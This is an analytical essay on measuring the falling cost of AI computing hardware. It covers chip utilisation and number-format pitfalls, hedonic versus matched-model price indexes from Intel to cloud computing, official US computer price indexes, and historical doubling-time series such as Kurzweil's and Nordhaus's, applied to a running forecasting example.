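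The newest evidence weakly suggests the opposite. At 21% of its peak, a GB300 training Beam did about 470 trillion useful operations a second. The average H100 in the 608 jobs did about 250 trillion, so useful speed rose 1.9-fold while peak speed rose 2.3-fold. If utilisation kept falling at that pace, the example's wait would be about half a year longer. But this compares one mixture-of-experts run with an average over many different jobs. The H100s in *Deep Ignorance* did 558 trillion, more than Beam's newer chips, so the kind of model probably matters more here than the generation of chip.

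There is still reason to expect some decline. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, a gap of 0.22 doublings a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found memory lagging behind arithmetic. If useful speed followed bandwidth alone, the wait in the example would grow from 7.1 to 8.5 years.

That would be too pessimistic for training, where large matrix multiplications reuse the data they fetch. It is more accurate for forecasting how many copies of an AI system a company can run. Ma and Patterson found that the price of bandwidth in the stacked memory used by AI chips rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025. A series like that of Pilz and colleagues omits these effects because it defines performance as the advertised maximum.

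### Keeping the formats consistent

An MFU figure gives a chip's real speed only when multiplied by the peak speed it was calculated from. The 21% for Beam is a share of the BF16 peak. Multiplying it by the same chip's FP8 peak gives twice the real speed and puts the example's date 0.7 years too early. Using the FP4 peak gives six times the real speed and a date 1.9 years too early. Using the chip's ordinary FP32 speed gives too low a speed and a date 3.4 years too late.

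Mismatches like this can also produce figures above 100% of peak. If the H20 server had eight chips, its 16,500 input tokens a second come to 103% of its 16-bit peak, so it almost certainly did much of the arithmetic in FP8. Against the FP8 peak, the figure is 52%. The H100 figures for DeepSeek in the table would also halve if that server ran mostly in FP8. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) deliberately divides by the BF16 peak to put runs in different formats on the same scale, and notes that its FP4 runs can therefore exceed 100%.

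Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect during a month of training on 6,144 GB200s. When engineers switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone, the chips did about as much work per second as before, but MFU went up because BF16 has a lower peak. For runs that mix formats, Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak, which is the total number of operations divided by the time the chip would need to do them all, each at its format's peak speed. In the earlier example of a B300 that does 90% of its operations in FP4, the effective peak is about 9,200 trillion operations per second, compared with 14,000 trillion on the datasheet.

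## Adjusting for quality: the methods of price statisticians

Even after a correction for utilisation, FLOP per dollar counts arithmetic speed as a chip's only quality and leaves out improvements in memory, links to other chips, power use and software. Epoch AI warns that most of these can make a chip's real performance per dollar differ substantially from the datasheet figure. Memory bandwidth, for example, has grown about 0.22 doublings a year more slowly than arithmetic speed. A measure that gave the two equal weight would improve about 0.11 doublings a year more slowly than FLOP per dollar, which would move the running example's date 0.6 years later.

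Price statisticians call this problem quality adjustment, which means separating a change in price from a change in what the product can do. They have worked on it for computers since the 1960s, and their methods show what FLOP per dollar leaves out and what it gets right.

### How the indexes work

The simplest method is the matched-model index, which follows identical products from one period to the next and averages their price changes. Because each product's quality stays the same, any change in its price is a true price change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explains that difficulties arise when the product or the technology behind it changes. A new chip has no earlier price to compare with, so it enters the index only in its second period on sale.

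A hedonic index uses a regression, a fitted equation, to estimate how price depends on a product's qualities. The most common version is the time-dummy regression. For chips with speed as the only quality, it is:

**ln *P*(*i*, *t*) = α + β ln *X*(*i*) + δ *D*(*t*) + ε(*i*, *t*)**

*P*(*i*, *t*) is the price of chip *i* in year *t*, and *X*(*i*) is its speed. *D*(*t*) is the time dummy, which equals 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. β is the percentage by which price rises when speed rises by 1%, and ε is the part of the price that the other terms don't account for. To include memory or power use, the analyst adds another term like β ln *X*. The coefficient of interest is δ, because *e*^δ − 1 is the proportional price change between the two years for a chip of constant quality.

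To build an imputed hedonic index, an analyst fits a separate equation for each year and uses it to estimate unobserved prices, such as what a new chip would have cost a year before its release. The analyst then averages the price changes of all the chips, including the new ones.

Suppose chip A performs 100 trillion operations a second and costs $10,000, and chip B performs 200 trillion and costs $20,000. A year later their prices are unchanged, and their maker launches chip C, which performs 400 trillion and costs $20,000.

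- **Matched model.** A and B kept their prices, so the index does not move.
- **Time dummy.** Fitting the equation to all five prices gives β = 0.6 and δ = −0.092, a fall of 9%.
- **Imputation.** Price was proportional to speed in the first year, so C would have cost $40,000. It costs half that. The geometric mean of no change, no change and a 50% fall is a fall of 21%.
- **Time dummy with launch prices only.** The analyst drops the second-year prices of A and B. Now β = 1 and δ = −0.693, a fall of 50%.

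| Index | Price change at constant speed | Wait in the running example if hardware kept this rate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model | 0% | 10.0 |
| Time dummy, all prices | −9% | 8.8 |
| Imputed hedonic | −21% | 7.5 |
| Time dummy, launch prices only | −50% | 5.0 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the indexes give different weights to the unchanged prices of A and B. If people still buy those chips in large numbers, the average buyer has gained little. If almost everyone has moved to C, the price of computing has halved. Sales figures would show which is the case, but statisticians often don't have them.

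FLOP per dollar is a special case of the time-dummy equation in which β is 1 and speed is the only quality included. The equation then gives the trend in price divided by speed. Fixing β at 1 makes sense for a training run, which combines operations from many chips. Two chips that each perform 100 trillion operations a second can do the work of one that performs 200 trillion, if the network between them is fast enough. But twice the speed may be worth much more than twice the price to someone buying one processor for one computer.

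### A matched-model index for AI chips

Epoch AI's sales data allow the same comparison for real chips. The H100's performance per constant dollar rose 25%, from 0.80 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.00 in the last quarter of 2025 on Epoch AI's scale. This matched-model gain for one chip is about 8% a year, compared with 49% a year for the sales-weighted average.

The 8% is the rate at which computing got cheaper for someone who kept buying the same chip, while the 49% is the rate for the average dollar spent, as buyers moved to better chips. A developer planning its largest training run in 2030 will not be buying H100s, so the 49% is much closer to what a forecaster needs. In the running example, the wait is 9.0 years at the 8% rate and 6.3 years at the 49% rate.

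Other chips would show even less improvement. The series holds their prices fixed, so their price-performance rises only at the rate of general inflation. A spending-weighted matched-model index of all the chips named in Epoch AI's table would rise about 7% a year.

Comparing launch prices gives a result close to the sales-weighted one. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times what a P100 cost in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, or just under 50% a year. Both rates are based on TPP, so they include the gain from shorter number formats.

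The data also show why the H100's own price is a poor guide. In the last quarter of 2025, an H100 offered less than half the performance per dollar of a GB300, yet its estimated price had fallen by only $4,000 since 2023. Buyers therefore moved away from it, and quarterly spending on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, fell from $19.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $0.6 billion a year later. NVIDIA was selling both the H100 and the GB300, so it did not need to cut the H100's price to match the GB300's performance per dollar.

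### From mainframes to personal computers

Until December 1985, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, held its price index for computers at 100. In effect, it assumed that a dollar always bought the same amount of computer. That month it introduced hedonic indexes for computers and peripherals, which it had developed with IBM.

BLS's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* collects economists' earlier findings of rapid price falls. Chow found that quality-adjusted mainframe prices fell 21% a year from 1960 to 1965. Triplett, who also did much to define the matched-model method, found that they fell 27% a year from 1953 to 1972. Gordon, in *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (1987), built an index that fell 19.8% a year from 1951 to 1984, or roughly 1,500-fold in all. These rates are strikingly similar given how different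 the machines and samples were.

The BLS began its own research in 1987. In one of its regressions for personal computers, an extra megabyte of memory added $1.69 to the price. If a maker replaces a $1,500 computer with one that has 32 more megabytes and charges the same, the extra memory is worth $54, and the BLS method treats the change as a 3.6% fall in price.

Pakes (2003) showed in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* how much of a price decline a matched-model index can miss. He gathered prices and features for 150 to 250 personal computers a year from 1995 to 1999. His hedonic index fell 15–19% a year, while his matched-model indexes barely moved.

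The cause was selection. About 85% of the machines on sale in one year had gone by the next, and the matched-model index could use only those still on sale. Those that disappeared were mostly ones that newer products had made obsolete, so their market value had fallen most, and dropping them removed the largest price falls from the average. A hedonic index keeps them, because the regression can estimate what an obsolete machine would sell for now. Pakes also argued that, under fairly weak conditions, a hedonic index understates the benefit to consumers, because people who could still afford last year's machine at its new price will usually choose something they like better.

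### Intel stops cutting its prices

The best-known dispute over chip prices began when Intel changed how it priced its older chips. The Producer Price Index (PPI), which the BLS compiles from the prices that US producers charge, covered microprocessors with a matched-model index. The method worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it launched new ones. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009.

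When each chip's price stays fixed, a matched-model index shows almost no change, however good the new chips are. Byrne and colleagues instead ran a time-dummy regression on pairs of neighbouring years, using 177 Intel desktop chips. They measured quality with scores from SPEC, an industry body that times processors on standard programs. They used only each chip's first four quarterly prices, because later list prices might not reflect discounts or might belong to chips that hardly anyone still bought. Economists who studied IBM's mainframes in the 1980s had preferred launch prices for similar reasons.

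| Annual price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Chip specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All of the methods give similar results for the years when Intel was cutting prices, but they diverge afterwards. The last row uses specifications such as clock speed and number of cores instead of SPEC scores. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of heat, and Intel improved performance in other ways. Byrne and colleagues concluded that a regression on specifications misses those improvements, since it implies that chip quality did not rise between 2010 and 2013.

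As a check on their result, they noted that the average list price of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013 while performance kept rising, so the quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster than 11% a year. But part of the 11% may come from a change in which chips had SPEC scores, which weakens the check. The average launch price of chips with scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

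### The reply from the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, repeated the exercise at the BLS and found that prices fell 45% a year for 2009–2013, close to the original estimate. SPEC publishes a "speed" score, which times one task at a time, and a "rate" score, which measures many tasks running at once. When they used the rate score in the regression, the estimated fall shrank to 30% a year. With nine variables, including both scores, cores, clock speeds and power, it shrank to 9%.

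The choice of score matters because very different chips can have similar single-task speed scores. Sawyer and So cite three Intel processors with speed scores of 71 to 73 that have two, four and eight cores and cost $117, $339 and $999. If a sample shifts towards chips like the first, a regression that uses only the speed score will count the shift as a fall in price. Byrne and colleagues had reported that the two scores gave very similar results, and neither side has explained why Sawyer and So found such a large gap between them.

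Sawyer and So also ran regressions with all 512 possible combinations of their nine variables. The average fall in price was 14% a year, and the specification that Byrne and colleagues preferred gave the fastest fall. This makes the result from Byrne and colleagues unusual but not necessarily wrong, since many of the 512 regressions leave out performance altogether.

Since January 2018 the BLS has used a time-dummy regression for desktop processors in the PPI. The regression always includes PassMark, another performance benchmark, and the BLS picks the other variables by testing which combination best predicts prices not used to fit the model. For 2009 to 2017, this method gives a price fall of about 11% a year. Individual estimates are rough. In BLS's *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the first result was a price rise of 0.7% from 81 observations,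 with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true change could have been anywhere from an 11% fall to a 13% rise.

A simpler comparison supports the slower rate. Adams and Sawyer's *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (2024) reports that the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. That is 11.5% more performance a year for the same money, or a 10% annual fall in the price of performance. The BLS method also uses PassMark, so this comparison isn't an independent test of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the disputed years from 2009 to 2013.

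Much of the remaining disagreement is about units. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions for 2006–2013, β was between about 2 and 3, so a processor with twice the performance typically sold for around six times the price. An index built this way treats a doubling of performance as worth far more than twice as much. That may be right for a price index, because buyers did pay such premiums. But a forecaster who counts operations should not read the 42% as the rate at which performance got cheaper.

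### Flamm's objections

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Flamm (2020) examined whether chip costs were still falling at their historical rate. He agreed with the BLS that the fast decline came from leaving out variables. His own hedonic index, which used monthly Intel list prices and detailed specifications, fell 50% a year between late 2001 and early 2004, but only 3.5% a year between November 2010 and July 2014.

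Flamm argued that performance scores can't stand in for specifications even if buyers care only about performance, because a chip's price also depends on what it costs to make, and features such as extra cache memory raise that cost. He simulated a market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. A regression with the right set of variables estimated a fall of about $10. A regression with only speed estimated a fall of $75, because it counted changes in the other features as a price cut. The simulation shows that a large error is possible, but not how large the error was for Intel, since Flamm chose the costs and features himself.

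Flamm also questioned the use of early prices. Intel's economic expert had told the European Commission that production of a new processor starts low and takes three to five quarters to build up, so sales are small in the first four quarters. NVIDIA's H100 followed the same pattern. By the end of its first year on sale, in the third quarter of 2023, buyers had spent only about 12% of the 2023–2025 total for H100s and H200s, and spending peaked a year later. An index that dropped the H100 after four quarters would have missed most of its sales. Epoch AI avoids this problem by weighting chips by sales, but it has to estimate those sales.

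To test whether Intel's list prices had diverged from what people paid, Flamm compared them with online retail prices for 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006. But his retail data end in 2010, just as Intel's prices became almost completely static. They also provide little evidence of what large computer makers paid, since those companies negotiated private discounts.

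### The case against hedonic indexes

Critics most often complain that the coefficients make no sense, which they take as a sign that the equation is unreliable. In Pakes's regressions for personal computers, the coefficient on processor speed changed sign from year to year. In Sawyer and So's nine-variable regression, a higher speed score went with a lower price in every period.

Pakes replied that the coefficients have no reason to be stable, because the price of a feature includes the seller's markup over the cost of making one more unit, and markups change whenever a rival launches something better. He argued that only the index matters, and his barely moved when he changed the list of features. Flamm added that when several features move together, the software has to drop one of them, and the coefficients on the others vary widely while the estimated price change stays the same.

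That defence held for personal computers because expensive machines tended to be better in every way, so one feature could stand in for another. It failed for Intel's processors, where the choice of variables changed the estimate from 9% to 45% a year. An analyst therefore has to check, for each product, whether the index stays stable when the variables change.

Pakes objected that the time-dummy method holds coefficients constant between periods, but Gorajek (2021) argues that this and similar criticisms of the method are flawed. In practice, the better choice may depend on sample size. Adams and Sawyer simulated markets in which old chips never change price, and with around 100 chips the plain time-dummy method had the smallest error of the hedonic formulas they tried. A more flexible version, with separate terms for chips entering and leaving the market, needed about 500 observations to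 do better. Epoch AI's sales data cover 24 AI chips, so a regression on speed, memory, interconnect and power together would give very noisy estimates.

Omitted qualities can bias an index in either direction. A measure of speed alone overstates progress if memory improves more slowly than speed, and understates it if an unmeasured quality, such as reliability, improves faster. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* argues that conventional hedonic indexes may overstate the fall in the price of computing when software has not caught up with new machines, but it also cites Benkard and Bajari's argument that unobserved features can bias an index upward. The software problem applies to AI chips too, for example when developers can't yet use a chip's FP4 speed for training.

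A hedonic index also can't distinguish price declines caused by better technology from those caused by lower profit margins. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, so part of the rapid price fall of the 1990s may have come from shrinking margins. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against treating chip prices as a measure of technological progress even over fairly long periods. A forecast should treat shrinking markups, such as a fall in NVIDIA's margin, as a one-time gain that doesn't steepen the trend.

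Quality adjustment can also lead a forecaster to count the same gain twice. Better memory raises utilisation, so this happens when a forecaster uses a price index adjusted for better memory and then adds a rising utilisation rate. It is safer to keep FLOP per dollar as the price term and include the effects of memory and interconnect in the utilisation rate.

### Cloud computing

Statisticians face the same choices when they price rented computing, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) reviews the main attempts. Byrne and colleagues built hedonic indexes for Amazon's rented computing and databases and a matched-model index for its storage. Coyle and Nguyen lacked enough data for a regression, so they divided Amazon's prices by its own unit of computing performance, the cloud equivalent of FLOP per dollar. At the BLS, Sawyer and O'Bryan tested time-dummy regressions for the cloud part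 of the PPI, using either a provider's benchmark or the features of the underlying processors.

Adams and Sawyer note that cloud prices, like Intel's, mostly change when a provider replaces one product with another, so a matched-model index is likely to miss the gains there too. Zhu finds the same pattern in the prices of AI models.

### Why the official computer index rose

Official US figures seem to contradict what forecasters assume about hardware. According to BEA's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* (2026), computer prices rose at annual rates of 0.7%, 5.8% and 1.6% in the first three quarters of 2025, fell at 2.4% in the fourth, and rose at 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026. An annual rate is the change that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so prices rose 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026 itself. Over 2025 as a whole,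 this index rose 1.4%, and BEA's *Computers and Peripheral Equipment (chain-type price index)* (2026), which covers what businesses buy, rose 1.8%.

Over the same year, spending-weighted performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data rose about 80%. In current dollars, the price of a unit of AI computing fell by roughly 43%.

One reason for the gap is that the indexes cover different goods. The official series for final sales covers computers in general, most of which are not AI servers. For consumer goods, BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* describes the Consumer Price Index for laptops, tablets, printers and smart speakers. Few of these goods have improved nearly as fast as AI chips.

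When a new model of personal computer replaces an old one in the CPI, analysts value the improvement at the price of the parts, such as extra memory or a better processor. An improvement that adds $50 of parts counts for $50, however much it speeds up the computer. When memory prices rise, a computer with the same memory as before costs more, with no gain in quality to offset the increase. Memory prices rose steeply in early 2026, which probably explains much of the 13.9%.

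The last reason is the one Byrne and colleagues identified for processors. Most gains in AI computing arrive with new chips. An index that followed each AI chip's own price through 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates, would have fallen only about 3% in current dollars. The other 40 points of the decline came from buyers moving to Blackwell chips. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* reports that Byrne and colleagues suspected a similar measurement problem in the official computer indexes. They found it odd that computer prices had not followed the rapid fall they had measured in processor prices.

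A forecaster who used the official 2025 rate as the hardware trend would project FLOP per dollar to fall slightly each year. That would put the running example's date 10.2 years away, compared with 6.3 years at Epoch AI's rate. The official index is useful for checking whether a household or an office is paying more for a computer of a given grade, but it should not set the price term for an AI training run.

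## Fitting the trend, and why published series disagree

Forecasters usually take a hardware doubling time from someone else's chart of past machines. Published doubling times range from 0.9 to 4.8 years, and in the running example those extremes give waits of 4.8 and 8.3 years. The charts cover different decades and kinds of machine, and some count instructions while others count floating-point operations. A few also contain errors large enough to change the slope.

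### The long historical series

Researchers who wanted a trend that starts before GPUs have mostly extended one another's lists of machines. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extrapolates past trends and predicts that cheap machines will have enough hardware to match the brain in the 2020s. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) estimates the cost of computation back to hand arithmetic, and *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) revises those estimates.

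Sandberg and Bostrom fitted their own trends for a 2008 report on simulating brains, and Muehlhauser and Rieber updated an older dataset in 2014. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares these studies. AI Impacts (2017) collected GPU prices to check whether the trend had held, and the Median Group published its own GPU dataset in 2018.

| Series | Years | Machines | Performance measure | Price measure | Doubling time (years) |
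|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | To the late 1990s | Calculators and computers | Addition and multiplication speed, converted to MIPS | Cost of the machine | See Nordhaus (2001), who reused the data |
| Kurzweil | Twentieth century | 49 calculators and computers | Instructions per second | Constant dollars | 3 (1910–1950), 2 (1950–1966), then 1 |
| Nordhaus (2001) | 1940–2001 | 107 devices, including older calculators | MIPS equivalent | Capital and running costs, constant dollars | 1.6 |
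| Nordhaus (2007) | 1945–2006 | 253 devices, including older calculators | Index of standard tasks per second | Capital and running costs, constant dollars | 1.9 to 1980, then 1.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | Computers in McCallum's list | MIPS, or FLOP/s on a benchmark | 2007 dollars | 1.7 (MIPS), 2.3 (FLOP/s) |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | Computers, in recent years CPUs only | MIPS | Cost of the machine | 1.6 |
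| Median Group | About 2000–2018 | 223 NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | FP32 FLOP/s | Price of the card | 1.5 |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Xeon Phi | Peak FP32 FLOP/s | Mostly recommended launch price | 3.0–4.8 |
| AI Impacts | To early 2017 | Best-value GPUs | PassMark score | Price at the time | 3.7 |

### What the MIPS series count

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one order to a processor, such as adding two numbers or moving one, and a processor carries out instructions in time with an internal clock:

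**MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)**

A processor that runs at 100 million cycles a second and needs two cycles per instruction executes 50 million instructions per second, or 50 MIPS. But instructions differ in how much work they do. A division takes more work than an addition, and a 64-bit operation more than a 16-bit one. In a revised version of *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) compared using MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. In practice, engineers often ran a standard program and divided the result by the score of a 1970s computer, the VAX 11-780, which counted as 1 MIPS.

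Nordhaus wanted to measure the cost of getting set tasks done. His 2007 index gives a value of 1 to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He mainly used addition speed for machines before the Second World War, a formula that also includes memory and input-output time for those up to about 1975, and benchmark programs for later ones. A chain of different measures could drift over a trillionfold improvement, so he tested it by having a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Based on the times, the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ on the chained index.

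Nordhaus's price is closer to a rent than a purchase price. It includes 10% a year in interest, plus depreciation and running costs, and assumes each machine is used 2,000 hours a year. Datacenter chips run up to 8,766 hours a year, so his figures overstate an AI developer's capital cost per computation by a factor of about four, which is an error in the level of the series. Nordhaus lowered his assumed depreciation from 30% in the 2001 paper to 10% in the 2007 paper, which halves the yearly capital cost of every machine and leaves the slope almost unchanged.

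Using McCallum's list, Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew faster than FLOP/s per dollar, with a tenfold gain every 5.6 years (95% interval 5.3 to 5.9) compared with every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). In the running example, these rates give waits of 6.3 and 7.0 years. AI forecasts depend on floating-point operations, so the slower rate is the relevant one, but the FLOP/s benchmark ran on general-purpose computers and is weak evidence about tensor cores.

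### Shared ancestry

Nordhaus, Muehlhauser and Rieber, and Sandberg and Bostrom all estimate a doubling time of 1.6 or 1.7 years for MIPS-like measures. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because at least two of the estimates share a data source. Nordhaus's 2001 paper drew heavily on Moravec's data and also used data from Kurzweil. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a 2006 dataset by Koh and Magee, and AI Impacts found that most of that dataset also came from Moravec.

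Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate list of processor prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum, so their 1.7 years is a better check on Moravec's data, though AI Impacts suspects that the lists draw on similar sources. Nordhaus's 2007 paper isn't a further check, because its data through 2003 come largely from McCallum. These studies amount to perhaps two independent pieces of evidence, and both cover computers from before GPU training. Studies of the GPU era also share data, since Epoch AI's 2022 study includes the Median Group's cards.

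### Errors in the data

Nordhaus could not find out how anyone had derived the figures for the earliest machines. He asked the compilers and got no useful answer, then tracked down at least partial records for 10 of the 18 oldest systems. When he rechecked Moravec's data for the 2002 version, he found some of it inaccurate. His estimate of growth since 1940 fell from 55% a year to nearly 50%, which moves the running example's date by only about two months. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists Kurzweil's sources, which include several online chronologies, a magazine article and an Army history.

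AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical axis on Nordhaus's 2001 chart seems to be off by a factor of about ten million. This would make any price read from the axis wrong, but it would not affect the slope.

Wikipedia's list of the price of a billion FLOP/s implies a tenfold fall in price about every four years, much faster than Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years. AI Impacts called the list "dubious" because many entries had no citation. Its researchers spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry and failed. That entry was less than a tenth of the lowest price they could find. The list also has only two entries from before 1990. AI Impacts therefore relied on Sandberg and Bostrom for the long-run FLOP/s trend.

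Errors that hardly matter over a century can hide the trend in a short series. Grace (2017), who worked on the AI Impacts study, pointed out that points on a long chart can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without obscuring the trend, because it covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, for example, rises 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years. If its first point were wrong by a factor of a thousand, a line between the two ends would give a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.0 years instead of 1.6. Grace found recent prices falling tenfold in about twelve years, so six years of progress is only about a factor of three, and a single threefold error could hide all of it.

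Her team acknowledged a bias in its procedure. The researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favour results they already found plausible. Most of these datasets likely have the same bias.

### The Median Group's two doubling times

The Median Group's doubling time for GPU price-performance is cited as both 1.5 and 3.5 years. Epoch AI's table of earlier studies gives 1.5 years, equivalent to a tenfold gain every five years. The Median Group corrected its estimates after Epoch AI reported problems with them, and the two figures may come from before and after that correction. This is a guess, because Epoch AI doesn't describe what changed. The 3.5-year figure may instead come from confusion with another number. AI Impacts gives 3.5 to 4 years as the time for a *tenfold* gain in the older series since the 1990s, and Cotra put the doubling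 time for 2008 to 2018 at three to four years.

In the running example, using 3.5 years instead of 1.5 moves the date from 6.0 to 7.8 years away. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between them, because Epoch AI's 2022 trend for all GPUs covers most of the same cards and many others, and its 95% interval excludes both.

The oldest cards may explain part of the Median Group's 1.5-year doubling time. Of the GPUs from before 2006, Epoch AI found a published FLOP/s figure for only one, the chip in the Xbox 360. The Median Group had speeds for these cards from an unknown source. If those speeds were too low, they would lower the left end of the fitted line and make the trend too steep, so Epoch AI was right to drop the cards.

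### Start years and chip generations

Nordhaus's 2007 paper shows how much the start year matters. He let the trend's slope change every ten years and found that the cost of computing fell 22% a year between 1975 and 1985 and 74% a year between 1985 and 1995. He could not explain the slower decline in the first decade. These are logarithmic rates, so dividing 0.693 by each gives doubling times of 3.2 and 0.9 years. In the running example, these doubling times would imply waits of 7.6 and 4.8 years.

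A logarithmic growth rate is easy to mistake for ordinary annual growth. Nordhaus gives a logarithmic rate of 64% a year for the period after 1980, which means a doubling time of 1.1 years. Reading it as ordinary annual growth would give 1.4 years.

Moravec's forecast changed with the period he had in mind. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that by 2009 he expected machines to need another 20 to 30 years to match the brain, apparently because he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for such a slowdown, and Nordhaus's rates for 1985 to 2006 are the fastest in his series.

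The 2017 AI Impacts study did find a slowdown, but its data cover different hardware from the older series as well as different years. It follows GPUs, which by then gave more speed per dollar than CPUs, and it measures peak FP32 speed in years when designers were moving chip space to shorter formats. Its PassMark series, which uses benchmark results instead of datasheet speeds, gave a similar rate, so the slowdown in ordinary GPU performance was probably real. AI arithmetic may still have become cheaper at a faster pace, as Bergal's later FP16 estimates suggest.

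Short windows have a further problem because price-performance rises in steps. The best value on the market often stays the same for a year or more and then jumps when a new generation arrives. Suppose it doubles every 2.5 years and stays flat in between. A six-year window then contains two or three jumps, so comparing its ends gives a doubling time of 3.0 or 2.0 years. A 16-year window contains six or seven, which gives 2.7 or 2.3 years. Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales cover three years, so they have the same weakness.

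### All machines or only the record-setters

Kurzweil's chart, in the extended version that the investor Steve Jurvetson maintains, shows only the machines with the best price-performance of their day, as STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) explains. Other products would fall somewhere below them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, also kept only machines that beat every earlier one, because no historical list is complete and an analyst who follows records doesn't need to know about all the ordinary machines.

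However, records are very sensitive to a single bad entry. A machine listed at a tenth of its true price keeps the record until the price-performance of real machines improves tenfold. At a 2.5-year doubling time, that takes 8.3 years, during which the series looks flat. AI Impacts reduced this risk in its PassMark data by following the 95th-percentile machine among the 50 best-value GPUs, because the cheapest entries appeared and disappeared too erratically to be believable.

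A trend line fitted to all machines is steadier but includes products that few developers would buy. Fitting only the record-setters does not always give a faster trend. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the record-setters improved more slowly than the whole set, as described in the section on chip populations.

### A straight line or an accelerating curve

On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line. The trend through Kurzweil's 49 machines curves upwards, so he concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. His explanation is that each technology, such as vacuum tubes or transistors, improves until it nears its limits, and then another takes over and improves faster. Jurvetson's essay *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) presents the extended chart as a double exponential that has held for over a century.

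Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth for all six measures of computing, storage and communication in Koh and Magee's data, but they could not tell which accelerating curve was right. Two exponential trends joined at a single bend fitted about as well as a double exponential or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. These curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. Nordhaus, looking at much the same history, put a single sharp break at about 1944. Unlike a smoothly accelerating curve, a break in 1944 gives no reason to expect acceleration now.

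Kurzweil committed himself to a formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, so it is possible to check him. With *S* as calculations per second per $1,000:

**log₁₀ *S* = 6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11.00**

For 2023 this gives about 10¹⁶ operations a second per $1,000. That year AMD's RX 7600 sold for about $270 and performed 21.4 trillion FP32 operations a second, or 7.9 × 10¹³ per $1,000, about 1/125 of the predicted figure. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 performed 661 trillion FP8 operations a second for $1,600, which is still 24 times too low. At a 2.5-year doubling time, a 24-fold gap equals more than eleven years of progress. Correcting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

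*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum essay, nevertheless puts the RX 7600 on Kurzweil's trend. On a chart that covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, a miss of two orders of magnitude is easy to overlook. The essay estimates a current doubling time of 0.93 years and roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with a tenfold gain under ordinary exponential growth. It argues that short recent datasets show only the "GPU paradigm" flattening out and can't be used to predict the next technology.

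The thousandfold figure is too high even by the essay's own assumptions. A constant 0.93-year doubling time gives about 180-fold in seven years, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold from 2023 to 2030. The author describes the fit as eyeballed. The essay's table of chips also mixes measures, listing the RTX 4090 at its ordinary speed and the H100 at its sparse tensor-core speed. In dense FP8, the RTX 4090 gives about six times as many operations per dollar as the H100, but the table shows the H100 well ahead.

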